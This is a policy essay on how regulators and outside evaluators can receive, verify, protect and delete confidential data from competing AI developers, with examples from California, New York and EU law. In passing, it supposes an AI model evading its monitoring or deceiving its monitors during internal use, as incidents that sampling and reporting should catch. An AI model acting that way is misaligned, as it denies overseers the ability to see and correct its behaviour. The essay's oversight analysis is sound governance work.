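# How a regulator can receive confidential data from competing AI developers: security, legal protection and independence

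## What firms hand over, to whom, and what can go wrong

Developers of advanced AI systems keep detailed records of how they build, run and test them. Regulators want some of these records to judge whether the systems are dangerous, and laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to supply part of them. Outside evaluators see more material by agreement with the firms. Competitors would also like much of this material. A body that receives this data from several rival developers therefore has to protect it from theft, keep it from the other firms, use it only as promised, and still reach conclusions that the firms may dislike.

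Firms hand over operational data, which is non-public information about how they train, deploy and evaluate their models. It includes incident logs, test results and figures on compute, the computing power that goes into a model. The developer that provides the data is the submitting firm. The regulator, public institute or outside evaluator that receives or inspects it is the receiving body. Some operational data consists of trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The requirement to take reasonable steps explains much of the firms' caution, since a developer that gave its methods to an official without a promise of confidentiality could later struggle to show that it had protected them.

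If firms published everything, regulators would not need to receive data in confidence, but publication would create other problems. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They said they would still share the fuller detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, examines what that promise could mean before a training run begins. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that many safety details need expert interpretation, so outsiders could not tell whom to trust from publication alone.

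### Three kinds of operational data

Belfield's list of training records includes the planned start and end dates of a training run, the expected compute, a description of the datasets, the predicted capabilities, and the computing cluster's location and security measures. Brundage and colleagues go further and include logs of how a firm allocates its compute, as well as the model's design and training procedures. Officials can check several of these items against each other, because duration, compute and dataset size should be roughly proportional to the predicted capabilities. Belfield points out that a mismatch could prompt further questions.

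A rival that obtained the dates and compute figures could estimate when the next model will appear, how capable it will be and what it cost, and then move its own launch. The datasets may be worth more, since a competitor may not know that a particular one exists. Developers scraped most of the web long ago, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* attributes much of the continuing improvement in models to specialised datasets. A foreign state with its own AI industry would want those datasets and the training methods, to spare its developers the cost of finding them. It would also want the cluster's location and details of its defences, for espionage or sabotage. A criminal would gain most from information about the defences, which shows how to reach a model worth stealing. However, Belfield notes that the site of a big training run will be increasingly obvious, because clusters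 are growing so large and their energy sources are so easy to observe by satellite.

Deployment records cover how people use a finished model and what goes wrong. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the reporting duties. California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. The EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories include the large developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity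 breach, such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Reports under the Code must also explain the chain of events and the root cause.

Until the firm fixes the flaw, an incident report that explains the root cause of an attack can show others how to repeat it. This makes incident reports the most useful deployment records for criminals and for states that want to break into systems another country relies on. Rival firms have more to gain from usage figures, which show where a firm's customers are, and from summaries of internal use, which may hint at unreleased models and at how much of the firm's research AI already does.

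Evaluation records contain test results, questions, scoring rules and logs of the model's answers. Private test questions need protection even from the firm being tested, because a developer that has them can train its model on the answers, on purpose or by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of the model's ability. A rival that obtained the records could do the same, and would also learn the other model's weaknesses. Logs from tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons may contain that help, so they could be more useful to a criminal than the score. A foreign state would learn what another country's best models can do, possibly before their release.

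These records also lose their sensitivity at different speeds. A launch date is worthless to a rival once the product launches, and a vulnerability loses most of its value once the firm fixes it. A training method stays valuable until others discover it, while a set of test questions can never be reliably reused after it leaks.

### Three kinds of receiving body

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models, and firms that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, and that they were less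 simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a public institute that works by agreement, so developers decide which of their models it tests. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Some cooperation continued, since Anthropic still wrote in December about its work with the Institute.

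METR is a private nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, and its access depends on terms agreed with each developer. In 2026 Anthropic shared internal data and documents with METR for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the company also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems. Evaluators with such access are called embedded evaluators.

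Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors over direct government audits because private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster than an agency, and because spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, so they have a stake in the answer. They still acknowledge that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the auditors' work. A regulator avoids much of that bargaining. But a developer has more to fear from a body that can fine it, and may have its lawyers trim every answer.

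### Four failures

A receiving body can leak data to outsiders. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, notified Congress that an intruder had gained access to its emails and attachments, including highly sensitive information about those banks' finances (OCC, 2025). In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC traced the breach to a service account, normally used by software rather than a person, that had administrator privileges (OCC, 2025). Tech Monitor, citing Bloomberg, reported that the intruder had access to more than 150,000 emails between June 2023 and early 2025.

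After the emails were stolen, Bank of America reportedly began to send information by routes it considered more secure, while Citigroup changed nothing, apparently because of existing oversight conditions, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*. Banks cannot easily refuse their supervisor, so an institute that relies on developers to share data voluntarily would probably lose access to more data after a similar breach.

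A store of several rivals' secrets is a more attractive target than a store of any one firm's secrets. In spring 2026, attackers breached Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to competing AI developers, through a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The breach put the developers' training methods at risk, along with personal data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A regulator that held the same developers' secrets would be just as attractive a target.

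Confidential data can also leak to a competitor without an intruder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one firm could take proprietary information to another. The negotiators have discussed having the firm's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. There is less evidence that the fear is justified. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that a former xAI engineer had allegedly taken. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to misappropriate anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The case concerned an employee, not an evaluator, but it suggests that a firm would find it hard to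 prove such a loss afterwards. An evaluator may also reveal one firm's method without copying a file, by asking engineers at the next firm why they do not use it.

Reuse for another purpose can harm a firm even when every recipient acts lawfully. Belfield mentions the allegation that more openness about datasets would reveal scraped copyrighted material and so provide evidence for lawsuits. A firm that expects its safety disclosures to turn up in a copyright case will disclose less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear penalties, competitive harm or liability. The Forum is an association of large AI developers and has an interest in making this argument, but its members also restrict reuse among themselves. Their sharing agreement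 permits nine categories of use, all tied to safety and security. However, the public may have a good claim to the second use. A court hearing a copyright case needs to know what is in the dataset, and a promise to keep safety data out of court could deprive the person suing of evidence. California, New York and the EU balance these interests differently in their confidentiality rules for submissions.

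Capture occurs when a regulator or evaluator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because an evaluator may want the next contract, an official may want a job at the firm, and either may come to rely on the firm's engineers to understand the evidence. Reuters found experts concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Both companies had said in September 2026 that evaluators should have editorial independence, yet people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, and paying auditors in ways that depend less on the audited firm. Capture is also the hardest of the failures to detect, because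 a softened judgement looks much like an honest one, while an intrusion may leave traces in a log.

### How one safeguard can weaken another

An invented regulator, the Office, makes the conflicts easier to follow. It has 40 staff, close to the 36 in the EU unit that Stan describes. Of these, 24 analyse data and 16 handle security, legal work and administration. By law, the Office receives training, deployment and evaluation records every quarter from four competing developers.

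| Developer | Share of the four firms' compute | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | The largest firm; several of the Office's analysts used to work there |
| B | 30% | A's closest rival; uses its strongest model only internally |
| C | 15% | Faces copyright lawsuits over its datasets |
| D | 5% | The newest firm; has found a cheaper way to train models |

Strict secrecy protects against leaks, but it also hides regulatory capture from the critics most likely to notice it. If the Office publishes a mild report on A and keeps all of the evidence secret, B learns nothing about A's methods, but critics cannot tell whether the evidence was reassuring or the analysts went easy on their former employer.

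Anthropic and a committee of the British Parliament disagree about whether the committee should see the full text of a METR report. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but the version others saw had confidential passages removed. Writing for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, White (2026) refused to give the committee the full text because the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers", and accepted that the omissions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a case for withholding material from publication does not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. Byrne's distinction seems sound, because a second confidential reader can check the first reader's conclusions without informing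 any rival. However, each extra reader is another place from which the data can leak. The data can also be hard to leave out, since a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

The Office could assign six analysts to each developer and forbid them to see the other firms' data, so that nobody who knows D's cheaper method meets with A. But the six assigned to A would have no other firm to compare it with and would have to rely on A's engineers for explanations, which is how regulatory capture tends to start. The Office would also lose the comparison across all four developers, which only it could make. Letting A's employees watch the analysts work would help A catch someone copying a file, but it would also show A which records worry the Office.

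Limits on reuse can also do both good and harm. C will probably write more frankly about its datasets if the law keeps its answers away from the people suing it, but a captured Office could cite the same rule to withhold evidence that another authority ought to have. Early deletion leaves less for a thief to take, but it also destroys the file that a later inspector would need to find out whether the Office had favoured A. Technical tools such as secure enclaves ease some of these conflicts by letting analysts work on data they cannot carry away. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's operator.

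The simplest protection is for the Office to ask for less data, since nobody can steal or reuse records it never received. But if it asks for too little, it has to take the four developers' word for the rest.

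## Asking for the least data that answers the question

Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed to answer a stated question, and keeping it only as long as the question requires. It starts before officials draft a request, when they settle which decision the data will inform. Officials who skip this step cannot tell which records are relevant, so they tend to ask for everything.

### Starting from the decision

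Suppose the invented Office has to decide whether to impose conditions on developer B, which uses its strongest model only internally. The model writes part of the code that will train B's next model, and the Office would order more human review if employees check too few of the model's changes. Before it writes to B, the Office should record which answer would lead it to act, for example a review rate below 95%. If no answer would change its decision, it should drop the question. Otherwise, it needs to ask only how many changes to the training code the model wrote between 1 July and 30 September, and how many of those a qualified employee reviewed before they took effect. The Office has to define "change", "qualified" and "review", since B could otherwise count a click on an approval button as a review. It does not need the code itself or an account of what the changes were for.

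*Article 91* of the EU AI Act offers a usable template. A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This is worth doing because officials rarely know how a firm keeps its records, and if they ask for a figure the firm doesn't log, they will get a guess. The firm may use the dialogue to talk officials out of a question, so they should record what they dropped and why. A careful request would also specify how precise the figures must be, who will read them and when the receiving body will delete them.

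Officials can draw some of their questions from existing work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about the models firms use internally, covering their capabilities, uses and safeguards and the firm's internal rules. Several can be answered with a single number or category, such as the share of internal computing that goes to these models, averaged over a month, or whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. The question about B's training code is adapted from the same list. Under the paper's proposals, firms could publish a general description of how they use the models, but would send details of particular training pipelines and the models' autonomy only to regulators or trusted third parties. Compute figures would also go only to these recipients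 if a firm could not summarise them safely.

Before a training run begins there are no logs to examine, so a regulator has to ask about the developer's plans. Belfield considers eight items and asks who should see each. Six are the dates, compute, datasets, expected capabilities, cluster and security measures. The other two are how the firm will watch for unexpected abilities during training, and who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long. Belfield sees little reason to keep the evaluators' names secret, because firms usually publish them after training. A firm could say publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell only its government which of the five RAND security levels it has reached and how. Where publishing the cluster's full details would add to the risk, they should go only to the government.

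Belfield would decide case by case, by weighing costs and benefits, who should see the dates, compute, datasets and expected capabilities of a planned run. Rivals could use all of this information, but it could also help schools, job centres and testers prepare. A receiving body can avoid part of this dilemma by taking the information in confidence, which also raises fewer competition-law concerns than developers sharing it privately among themselves. The extra work for firms should be small, because they already need this information to plan the run.

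### Six steps of intrusiveness

The Office could seek an answer about B's training code in six ways, each more intrusive than the last.

| Step | What B provides | What the Office can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | An executive's signature under the claim that employees reviewed at least 95% of changes | B's position, and who answers for it | Whether anyone counted |
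| Summary | A few pages on how review works and where B allows exceptions | Whether the procedure is sensible | Whether staff follow it |
| Computed totals | Counts from running the Office's query on B's own log | The review rate, by month and by type of change | Whether the log is accurate |
| Sample of records | 150 entries that the Office picks at random | Whether typical entries are accurate, and what a typical review involves | Rare faults, and changes that never entered the log |
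| Inspection on B's premises | Access to B's systems and engineers; analysts leave with notes only | Records the Office did not know to request, and how staff work in practice | Whatever the analysts lack time to examine |
| Full transfer | A copy of the whole log | Rare faults, and patterns that take months to find | Anything outside the log |

What the Office should ask for first depends partly on what the firm says. If B admits in a signed statement that employees reviewed only 60% of the changes, the Office can act at once, since B has little reason to invent a damaging answer. A reassuring answer needs more support. The Office should ask for a summary when the claim depends on what B means by "review", and for totals when the decision depends on a number. It should ask for a sample when the totals are reassuring and B had a motive to record things favourably. Faults in the sample, or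 references to records B did not mention, would justify an inspection.

A full transfer makes sense only if the analysis will take longer than a visit allows, or if the Office has to combine B's records with other firms' records. Even then, analysts may be able to work inside a secure enclave without taking a copy. Urgency can justify skipping steps, because a regulator that suspects imminent danger cannot wait three months for a summary.

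The steps do not rank the data by sensitivity. One sampled incident record that explains an unfixed flaw can be more useful to a criminal than a full year's totals. Inspection exposes more of B's secrets to the analysts than a small sample does, but leaves much less in the Office's systems for an intruder to steal. Embedded evaluators take inspection further by staying inside the firm.

EU law follows a similar progression. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained by request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Access may extend to source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make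 the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, so the developer can't learn what worried them.

Brundage and colleagues divide private audits into four levels, with more access giving the auditor more confidence in the conclusion. The lowest level takes a few weeks or months and relies on remote queries to the model and limited non-public information. A more extensive audit takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. A receiving body that stays at a low level should therefore make weaker claims in its findings.

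### What current rules request

California and New York learn about internal use mostly from summaries. California's quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duty from 1 January 2027, but the state office that receives the summaries must agree to any different schedule.

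Neither law lists what a summary must contain. Cal OES's reporting page for California's portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence and offers no template. One developer could send a page of general reassurance and another fifty pages of results, and officials would struggle to compare them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that both states receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data and have no independent way to verify them. The laws also don't specify which changes to a system require an update between reports.

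New York can probably repair some of this more easily. Its new office can issue regulations, possibly including additional reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could start by adding the questions from Charnock and colleagues to the quarterly summary. Officials would learn more from the answers to ten fixed questions than from a long document on subjects the developer chose, and the answers would probably expose fewer secrets.

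The EU leaves most of the data with the firm until an official needs it. Developers that signed the Code of Practice keep a standard set of facts about each model up to date, and can record them on the Code's *Model Documentation Form*. The AI Office may request only the items that are strictly necessary at the time, either for itself or for a national authority.

The *Model Documentation Form* covers the model's design, size, release dates, licences and intended uses. It also covers the training process, the reasons for the main design choices, the source and filtering of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Most descriptions are short, and the recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. Companies that build products on the model receive some of this information but not, for example, the amount of computing power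 used in training.

For several figures, the form requires more precision for the AI Office than for national authorities. The entries below describe an invented model.

| Fact | AI Office receives | National authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 170 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training data | 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens |
| Training time | 70 days, using 700,000 chip-days | 1 to 3 months |
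| Training compute | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | about 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

Other receiving bodies could also use ranges, since an official who only needs to know whether a model exceeds a size threshold doesn't need the exact figure. However, rounding makes false figures harder to spot. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). Six times 170 billion parameters times 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens gives 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the AI Office's figures agree with each other. A national authority can calculate only that the compute should lie between 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a developer could misstate it considerably without leaving that range. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so a mismatch in the exact figures may have an innocent explanation.

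Kwon and Casper observe that the EU requires detailed reports when a developer places a model on the market, but that the main document for purely internal systems is a high-level safety framework. A regulator that relied on the form would therefore learn little about B's strongest model, which is not on the market.

### What a sample of 150 records can find

Suppose B holds 100,000 incident records and has wrongly classified 2% of them as minor. The Office reads 150 records drawn at random. The chance that none of them is misclassified is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the Office has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misclassified record after reading only 0.15% of the log.

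If B has misclassified only 0.01% of the 100,000 records, ten are wrong, and the same sample has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the Office would have to read about 26,000 records, more than a quarter of the log. A small sample is therefore a good test for common faults but will almost always miss rare ones, which may matter most in AI safety. For example, ten concealed cases of a model evading its monitoring would be more alarming than 2,000 clerical errors.

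As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* records contains no faults, the receiving body can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3 divided by *n*. For 150 records that limit is 2%, so B's log could still contain almost 2,000 misclassified records. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every misclassified record they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of detecting a 2% fault rate falls from 95% to about 78%.

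The Office can raise its chance of finding serious faults by sampling more heavily where they are likely to be. Suppose automatic monitoring flagged 2,000 of the records, and all ten concealed cases are among them. A random sample of 150 from that group would include at least one concealed case about 54% of the time, and reading the whole group would find all ten. This depends on the Office guessing well where the faults are, so some of the sample should still come from the rest of the log.

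### Checking that submissions are true and complete

None of these probabilities hold if B chooses the records. B should first give the Office a final, numbered list of the entries, without their contents. The Office then draws the numbers and sets a short deadline. If B learns the numbers before it finalizes the list, it can tidy the selected records.

Digital fingerprints can prevent B from changing the list unnoticed. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string. B could send the Office a fingerprint of its log every night. When the Office requests records months later, it can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one B sent to see whether the log has changed.

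B can support this check without handing over the whole log. It can fingerprint each record, then repeatedly combine the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. To show that a record was among the original 100,000, B supplies the record and 17 other fingerprints. B should add a random string to each record before fingerprinting it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry by fingerprinting every likely value. The *Model Documentation Form* also lets a developer that distributes its model give a fingerprint (a secure hash) as evidence of the model's authenticity.

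A fingerprint shows that B has not altered the log since that night, but not that the entries were true when B wrote them or that B entered every incident. To find missing records, analysts have to start from evidence outside the log, such as customer complaints, employees' reports and emergency call-outs, and look for the matching entries. If 5 of 50 serious complaints have no matching entry, the log probably omits about a tenth of the incidents that lead to such complaints, and perhaps a larger share of those that customers never notice.

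Cloud bills provide an outside check on the training compute a developer declares. Suppose D declares a training run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the California and New York laws. D's cloud provider billed it for 5 million chip-days. A chip with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. The bill therefore corresponds to about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly twice what D declared. D may have hidden part of the run, but it may also have used the chips to serve customers, repeated failed experiments, or run the chips at about half the assumed efficiency. The Office can use the discrepancy to decide what to ask D next. If a developer owns its data centres, the Office would have to use electricity bills and chip purchases instead.

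Penalties matter most for statements that nobody can check in these ways. California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's law has the same prohibition and exception, but raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, the EU's fines also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million.

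How well a penalty deters false records depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the penalty. If a sample has a 1.5% chance of exposing a false record and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $15,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. Personal responsibility may deter more. The European Commission requires a qualified electronic signature on documents that developers send it digitally, and treats a document as not received if it cannot verify the signature. An executive who has to sign is likely to ask colleagues how they know the answer is right.

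### How long to keep the data, and how to show that it is gone

The receiving body can delete its copies early if the firm has to keep the originals. California and New York require developers that redact a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. Signatories of the EU Code keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Transparency Chapter*, they also keep old versions of the model documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, and must protect the documents from unintended alteration.

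How long a regulator keeps data should depend partly on enforcement deadlines. The European Commission has five years from the conduct in question to fine a developer. An investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it. A regulator that destroyed its evidence after six months, without requiring the firm to keep a copy, could lose a case it was entitled to bring.

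The Office could keep each kind of material for a different period. It could delete sampled records 60 days after it closes the question and B's time to object has passed. It could keep totals for five years, to compare one year with another, and signed statements and fingerprints for ten. A thief could learn almost nothing from the fingerprints, but in a dispute the Office could use them to confirm that B has produced the same log it held at the time. The Office should suspend deletion while an investigation is open. The EU AI Act also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

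Nobody can prove that no copy survives, but the receiving body can make deletion much easier to believe by encrypting each submission under a separate key and destroying that key when the data is due for deletion. This also makes backup copies unreadable, including any that technicians cannot find. The Office can give B a signed certificate listing the fingerprints of the deleted files, the date and the method, and an outside auditor can try to restore the files from backup.

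A deletion schedule that covers only the official database misses readable copies that analysts have exported and figures they have pasted into emails. The OCC breach exposed emails and attachments, which such a schedule would leave in place. The simplest remedy is to stop analysts from moving readable records out of the database. Their notes also need a deletion date.

### What narrow questions miss

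A regulator that asks only narrow questions may miss important facts it didn't know to ask about. If the Office asks B how many code changes employees reviewed, B can answer truthfully and never mention that the model has also begun to choose the training data. Kwon and Casper describe the general problem as circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Their example is a proposed US federal law that would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to investigate. Regulators in other dangerous industries rely less on asking the right questions. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

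The Office can ask for an index before asking for contents. B could list its internal models, the kinds of task each performs and the logs it keeps, without handing over the logs. The list is sensitive because it reveals unreleased models, but it is short, so it is easier to protect than the logs. The Office would have learned from it that a model was selecting training data. The Office can also end each request with an open question about any important change it has not asked about. A firm can answer that question evasively, so it works best where the penalty covers incomplete answers, as it does in the EU. *Article 91* also lets the European Commission request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, so the Commission can follow a narrow request with a broader one.

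People outside the formal process can also point out questions that a regulator has missed. California's law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act, so officials there need other sources more. After each surprising incident, the Office should check whether answers to its existing questions would have revealed the problem, and add a question if not.

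Even if the Office collected everything, its 24 analysts would still have to decide what to look for in four developers' records. But narrow requests are not enough for models like B's, which have no customers to complain and no outside researchers to test them. For those models, the Office needs the right to inspect without first showing that it suspects something. It should use that right a few times a year, at random, so that an inspection does not imply an accusation and no firm can predict where the analysts will look.

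## Keeping submissions out of public records and court cases

An official who promises to keep a company's data confidential may have no power to do so. In the early 1980s, the city of West Covina, California, assured a waste-disposal company that the financial data behind its request for higher rates would stay private. A newspaper asked for the data, and in *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983) a California appeals court ordered the city to release it, because a city's assurance cannot make a public record private. New York's highest court ruled similarly a year later, when the Washington Post sought insurers' board minutes from the state Insurance Department. The department had promised the insurers confidentiality, but the court considered the promise irrelevant to whether the records law applied. That department is now part of the Department of Financial Services, which houses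 New York's new AI office.

Public records laws let anyone see what an agency holds unless the legislature has made an exception, so a regulator's promise of confidentiality needs a statute behind it. An exemption usually lets officials refuse a request but leaves them free to release the document anyway, whereas a duty of secrecy forbids them to release it. Even then, a judge may be able to order someone to produce the document in a lawsuit. Preventing that normally takes a separate rule called a privilege.

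### California and New York

California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models, and reports from employees who raise safety concerns from the state's Public Records Act. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits. They said that disclosure could endanger public safety and hinder the response to an incident, but did not mention trade secrets. Developers still benefit from the exemption, but if a court has to decide a borderline case, they cannot point to a stated purpose of protecting their business.

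Cal OES invites developers and the public to submit reports "confidentially" through its portal, but the law protects some reports more than others. Officials must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", and must protect those reports from unauthorised access. These rules don't cover incident reports in general. If A's model deceives its monitors while A is using it internally, the incident report probably also counts as a report about internal use. If a customer was running the model, only the exemption protects the report. The law sets fines for developers but no penalty for an official who leaks a report.

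The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the RAISE Act's reporting rules. It copies much of California's text, but some of its changes affect how well it protects a submission.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions for internal-use reports | "all necessary precautions" | "all reasonable precautions" |
| Staff who may read them | those "with a specific need to know" | those "authorized to know" |
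| Incident reports | Exempt | Exempt |
| Employees' safety reports | Exempt | No provision |
| Copies passed to other agencies | Not mentioned | Exempt |

California's access rule is stricter than New York's because someone has to explain why a task requires the report. New York's office could authorise its entire staff and still comply, so it would do better to adopt California's test in its internal rules. New York protects forwarded copies more clearly than California does, but only against requests under its own records law. A federal agency that received a copy would handle requests for it under federal law.

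New York's exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section. A New York court would probably protect the summaries anyway, since section 1421 mostly concerns documents that developers must publish, and exempting those would achieve nothing. However, New York's courts read exemptions narrowly, so the legislature should correct the citation before someone challenges the exemption.

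The exemption could also fail to cover information the office requests later. The office may add reporting requirements, such as for information after an incident, but the exemption in the New York State Senate's text names only incident reports and internal-use assessments. To keep anything else confidential, a developer would have to rely on New York's general exemption for business information, which requires proof that disclosure would substantially injure its competitive position. This gives the office another reason to put new questions about internal models in the quarterly summary.

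The exemptions in both states cover incident reports sent to the state offices, but not a developer's 24-hour warning of an imminent danger to people, which may go to a local police force. Police could probably withhold the warning during an investigation, but the developer should still limit it to what responders need and put the technical explanation in its report to the state.

### Article 78 and the EU's right of access

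Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts and testing bodies, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect that data with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties separately bind Commission officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave. The AI Act amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) published in July leave Article 78 unchanged.

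Article 78 has no need-to-know rule as explicit as California's, but related rules partly make up for this. When the scientific panel that advises the AI Office asks for a developer's documents, only the member leading that work and the appointed contributors may read them, and only for a limited time, according to SpringLex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*.

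Some lawyers think Article 78 protects developers too well. *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) argues that a firm can delay an investigation merely by asserting that information is secret, while the regulator has to prove that it needs access. It proposes giving firms 30 days to justify a secrecy claim. If they don't, the regulator would receive the material in a secure environment. The argument relies partly on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. But that case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, not a regulator's powers.

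Gauci's criticism doesn't distinguish clearly enough between showing a secret to the regulator and letting the regulator show it to others. Article 78 mainly restricts what the regulator may reveal. A developer that wants to withhold data from the AI Office has to argue that the request goes beyond what is strictly necessary, and it risks a fine if it loses. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to set a deadline, once proceedings are open, for a developer to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document. If the developer does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides to release information that a developer still considers secret, it must notify the developer, which then has a week to object.

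Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents held by the EU institutions, still applies despite Article 78. Companies registered in a member state can also use it, so an American developer could file a request through its Dublin subsidiary. The Commission may refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It normally has to assess each document individually. For some files, such as those in merger cases, the EU courts let it presume that disclosure would be harmful, and the applicant then has to rebut that presumption.

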